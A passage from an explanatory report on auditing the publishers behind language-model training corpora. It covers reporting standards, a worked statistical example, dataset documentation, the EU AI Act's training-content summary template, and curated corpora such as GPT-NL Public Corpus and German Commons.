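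If A and B differ more than repeated runs of the same version do, the kind of institution matters even when language, topic and quantity are equal. If A, B and C give similar answers but all differ from D, the cause is more likely to be news text in general. If a difference appears at 20% but not at 4%, that would suggest that a small share of state text has little effect on most answers, though it could still matter on subjects where the state supplies much of the text.

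## Reporting an audit so that others can check it

An audit involves dozens of decisions, and a reader who sees only the final percentages can't tell how much each decision mattered. Techzine's account of the Dutch mC4 ranking, for example, leaves open whether the shares refer to documents or tokens. Other researchers can check an audit if its report contains these ten items:

| Item | What to state |
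|---|---|
| Corpus version | name, release and language code |
| Stage | raw, deduplicated, filtered or as sampled in training |
| Unit | documents, words, bytes or tokens, and the tokenizer |
| Denominator | all text or one genre, with or without text in the wrong language |
| Domain list | each labelled domain with its publisher, owner and category |
| Category rules | definitions and decisions on hard cases |
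| Coder agreement | kappa before the coders resolved conflicts, and the categories they confused |
| Intervals | sampling error and, if software did the labelling, the correction for its mistakes |
| Unresolved share | text whose publisher the auditor could not identify |
| Code | queries, scripts and raw labels |

The domain list may be the most useful item, because a reader who disagrees with a newspaper's category can change it and recalculate the totals. An auditor should leave a personal blog off the published list if its category reveals something sensitive, such as the blogger's religion.

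In their audit of Slovak FineWeb-2, Šuppa and colleagues drew 358 documents for their annotator, who labelled 255, and they report both numbers for each source. They also discovered that their tabulation had lost seven labels, and restoring these changed which method came out best. Nobody could have found or corrected this mistake without the individual labels.

### A miniature report

Suppose an auditor wants to know who publishes text in Velish, an invented language with two million documents in an invented corpus. The auditor counts documents and calculates each share out of all two million.

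| Step | Result | How an error would show |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the corpus | version 1.2, filtered, 2,000,000 documents | a reader who downloads version 1.2 counts a different number |
| Check the language | 22 of 400 random documents are in a neighbouring language (5.5%, interval 3.7% to 8.2%) | the final table gives a very different share, or foreign sites rank near the top |
| Group the addresses | 61,400 host names become 43,000 publishers | one "publisher" has documents on unrelated subjects by many authors |
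| Label the largest | two coders label all 300, which supply 60% of documents | a site's yearly count jumps, which suggests a new owner |
| Sample the rest | 400 documents from medium publishers (25% of documents) and 400 from small ones (15%) | a second sample gives shares well outside the intervals |
| Compare the coders | they agree on 172 of 200 publishers, κ = 0.83 | most disagreements involve the same two categories |
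| Look for copied text | not done, for lack of a reference collection | the same long passages appear on many domains |

The auditor then combines the three groups of publishers:

| Kind of publisher | 300 largest | Medium | Small | Whole corpus | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private news | 35% | 20% | 6% | 26.9% | 25.9% to 28.0% |
| Commerce | 10% | 24% | 30% | 16.5% | 15.3% to 17.8% |
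| Religious bodies | 8% | 12% | 8% | 9.0% | 8.2% to 10.0% |
| Government | 9% | 10% | 2% | 8.2% | 7.5% to 9.1% |
| Encyclopaedias | 12% | 2% | 0% | 7.7% | 7.5% to 8.2% |
| Spam | 5% | 8% | 16% | 7.4% | 6.6% to 8.4% |
| State-controlled media | 11% | 2% | 0% | 7.1% | 6.9% to 7.6% |
| Other known publishers | 5% | 10% | 16% | 7.9% | 7.1% to 8.9% |
| Wrong language | 4% | 6% | 10% | 5.4% | 4.8% to 6.3% |
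| Unknown | 1% | 6% | 12% | 3.9% | 3.3% to 4.8% |

Each share is an average weighted by the size of the group. To get its upper limit, the auditor first calculates a Wilson interval in each sampled group, then combines them:

upper limit = p + √(Σ Wₕ² × (uₕ − pₕ)²).

Here p is the category's share of the whole corpus, Wₕ is the group's share of all documents, pₕ is the category's share of the group's sample, and uₕ is the upper Wilson limit for pₕ. For religious bodies, the upper Wilson limits are 15.6% among medium publishers and 11.1% among small ones, so the upper limit for the whole corpus is 9.0 + √((0.25 × 3.6)² + (0.15 × 3.1)²), or about 10.0%. The lower limit is calculated the same way, but with the lower Wilson limits and a minus sign before the square root.

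These intervals cover only sampling error, which can be the smallest source of doubt. Suppose the coders disagreed about whether a daily newspaper with 50,000 documents was state-controlled. Counting it as state-controlled would raise that category's share from 7.1% to 9.6%, far outside the interval. The report should give both figures. If all the unknown documents also came from state-controlled media, the share would reach 13.5%.

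The report should also show how the shares change with a different unit or denominator. Excluding documents in the wrong language raises the state-controlled share to 7.5%. Counting words instead of documents raises the religious share from 9% to 24% if religious documents average 1,200 words and the whole corpus averages 450.

### Datasheets, data statements and dataset cards

Corpus builders have several standard ways to document their data. A datasheet answers a list of questions about why someone made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and who maintains it. A data statement is specific to language data and describes the people who produced the text, including their language variety and background. A dataset card is a dataset's introductory page on a hosting site. The mC4 card from Hugging Face, for example, has headings such as "Curation Rationale" and "Source Data".

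All three forms have room for information about authorship, but builders of web corpora rarely have it. A comparison of two web corpora with one from 2026 shows the difference:

| Information on authorship | CulturaX | FineWeb-2 | GPT-NL Public Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text came from | web address, with gaps, and source corpus | web address and crawl | named collection |
| Name of the publisher | no | no | for most collections |
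| Kind of institution | no | no | follows from the collection |
| Original author | no | no | for some collections, such as court rulings |

CulturaX and FineWeb-2 report the first two items on the list, version and stage, and give their sizes with units. An auditor has to add the domain list, the categories and the unresolved share.

A dataset can have many metadata columns and still not record who wrote each text. The Hugging Face card for FinePDFs, a corpus of text from PDF files, shows 23 columns, including six about language and four kinds of quality score, but none for the publisher or author. A program that uses only the metadata therefore can't tell who wrote the first example, a student council agenda, although a reader can tell from the text.

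### The European Commission's template

Dataset cards are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. Developers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

A developer has to list web domains only for pages that it crawled or that someone crawled on its behalf. The list must contain the top 10% of those domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies can list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

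Common Crawl is exempt from this rule because the template treats it as a public dataset. Developers must name and link to a public dataset if it makes up more than 3% of all their public data of that type, such as text. A company that took all its Swahili text from Common Crawl would not have to name any Swahili websites.

A complete list would still have gaps for an auditor. It doesn't have to show how much text came from each domain, and it ranks domains across all languages together, so the main publishers in a small language may be too small to appear. The template also calls for the "top and second-level domain". Read literally, that would be co.uk for bbc.co.uk.

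Developers may also interpret the 10% differently. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, pointed out that the wording leaves unclear how to measure size and whether the limit applies to each type of content or to all of it together. The list could be long in any case, since Slovak FineWeb-2 alone comes from 351,844 hosts, a tenth of which is about 35,000.

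In the template, developers describe which languages the data covers, focusing on the EU's official ones, but there is no breakdown by language. They can add regional details where these are readily available.

**Amounts.** The Commission says that developers need not disclose the exact mix of sources. For text, they choose one of three size ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Open Future, a policy organisation that had proposed its own version of the template, criticises the Commission in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* for using these ranges instead of precise figures on size and composition.

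**Enforcement.** The obligation has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and concerned their security and copyright practices.

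### What developers have published

Few developers published summaries before enforcement began. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or Mistral. By late 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker based on the same research, listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one.

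Most of the new summaries reveal little about publishers. The AI Accountability Lab reviewed 39 of them in August and found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Most developers said they had used Common Crawl but didn't specify which crawls, so an auditor could not examine the same pages.

Two later entries in the tracker show how much summaries differ: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5.

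| | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | more than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Named text sources | Common Crawl | FineWeb-2 and five other large datasets |
| Crawled domains | kinds of site only | none |
| Languages | "strong English coverage" and many others | 1,782 pairs of language and script |
| Code for preparing the data | no | published or promised |

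An auditor can use the Apertus summary to reconstruct much of the provenance mix by starting with FineWeb-2 and applying the developers' filters. One filter removes a website's pages from every crawl since 2013 if the site had blocked common AI crawlers by January 2025. Because many news publishers block such crawlers, this filter could noticeably reduce the share of news in some languages. If it does, an audit of the unmodified FineWeb-2 would overstate how much news Apertus was trained on.

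The summary is also incomplete, because the institute ticked the box for using crawlers but named no crawlers or domains. It may have ticked the box by mistake, since the summary otherwise describes only public datasets.

OpenAI says its most relevant crawled domains are academic, patent and other technical repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services, community and general-interest sites, and regional portals. Patents and shared documents also ranked high in the audits of C4 and Dutch mC4, so the description is plausible. But an auditor can't use the description to calculate any publisher's share or tell whether the mix of sites differs between Hungarian and English.

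In its summary, OpenAI gives the start date of its crawled data as about March 2013. The company was founded in 2015, so some of the oldest pages probably came from another organisation's archive. OpenAI also reports using AI models to create training data where data is scarce, including for some languages. AI models may therefore have written some of GPT-6 Astra's training text in small languages, and an audit of websites would not detect this.

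Developers can disclose more than the template requires. Blankvoort and colleagues note that SpeakLeash, the Polish project behind the model Bielik, used an optional field to mention Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two small languages of Poland. An auditor would learn far more from one extra line per language naming the five largest publishers than from the ranges for total size.

The tracker's grades are a poor guide to how much a summary reveals about authorship, because they measure how well developers filled in the template, and the template doesn't cover who wrote the text. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and Apertus 1.5 has a B+. But Bria 3.2 also has a B+, and its developer had little to disclose because it trained the model only on licensed data.

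### Corpora built from named collections

Developers can avoid much of the detective work by collecting text from known suppliers in the first place. The GPT-NL Public Corpus, which van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, built to train a Dutch language model, contains about 36.4 billion Dutch tokens. The team worked with councils, courts, archives and other organisations, and excluded any text whose licence might restrict commercial models. They publish a token count for each collection, so anyone can calculate a provenance mix:

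| Source of the Dutch text | Billion tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal council documents | 14.1 | 39% |
| Other Dutch government, parliament and courts | 9.1 | 25% |
| Machine-translated YouTube transcripts | 6.2 | 17% |
| Libraries and archives | 4.1 | 11% |
| Sentences generated from Wikidata | 1.3 | 4% |
| Openly licensed web pages | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| All other collections | 1.6 | 4% |

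These shares have no sampling error because the team counted whole collections. They can still be misleading, because some government documents may appear in several collections and the team did not remove duplicates between them. A council's files can also include text the council did not write, such as letters from residents and reports by consultants.

Software produced the wording of about a fifth of the Dutch text, even though the sources of that text are known. The speakers in the YouTube videos used English or Spanish, and software translated the transcripts. For the Wikidata text, a program turned facts from a public database into sentences, and Microsoft's Phi-4 rewrote them.

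The main drawback is a lack of variety. Almost two thirds of the Dutch text comes from government bodies, parliament and courts, while shops, blogs and forums are nearly absent. The public-domain texts from libraries and archives are at least 100 years old. The team left out Wikipedia because its licence requires anyone who adapts the text to share the result on the same terms, which they assumed might apply to a trained model. Van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus has less recent information about the world than FineWeb-2. They added the YouTube transcripts partly to include more authors.

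Strict rules also reduce the amount of web text. The team searched seven Common Crawl crawls for pages with Creative Commons licences and found 2.8 billion Dutch tokens, including duplicates. They then kept only sites with suitable licences in the header or footer, and manually checked every site with more than 250,000 words. About 40 million tokens, or 1.4%, remained.

To fill these gaps, the developers trained the GPT-NL model on another 25 billion Dutch tokens from news publishers and other partners, about 41% of the model's Dutch training text. They will publish only metadata about the partners' text, so an outside auditor can learn who supplied it but can't search it for copied press releases.

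German Commons, a similar corpus, has a different bias. Most of its 154.56 billion tokens, drawn from 41 sources, come from newspapers and books from the 1700s to the 1900s, according to The Decoder's *German Commons shows that big AI datasets don't have to live in*. Both projects depended on large amounts of text that national libraries and archives had already digitised. A language without such institutions may have only a few million openly licensed words, often from the same Bible societies and Wikipedia editors who dominate its web corpus.
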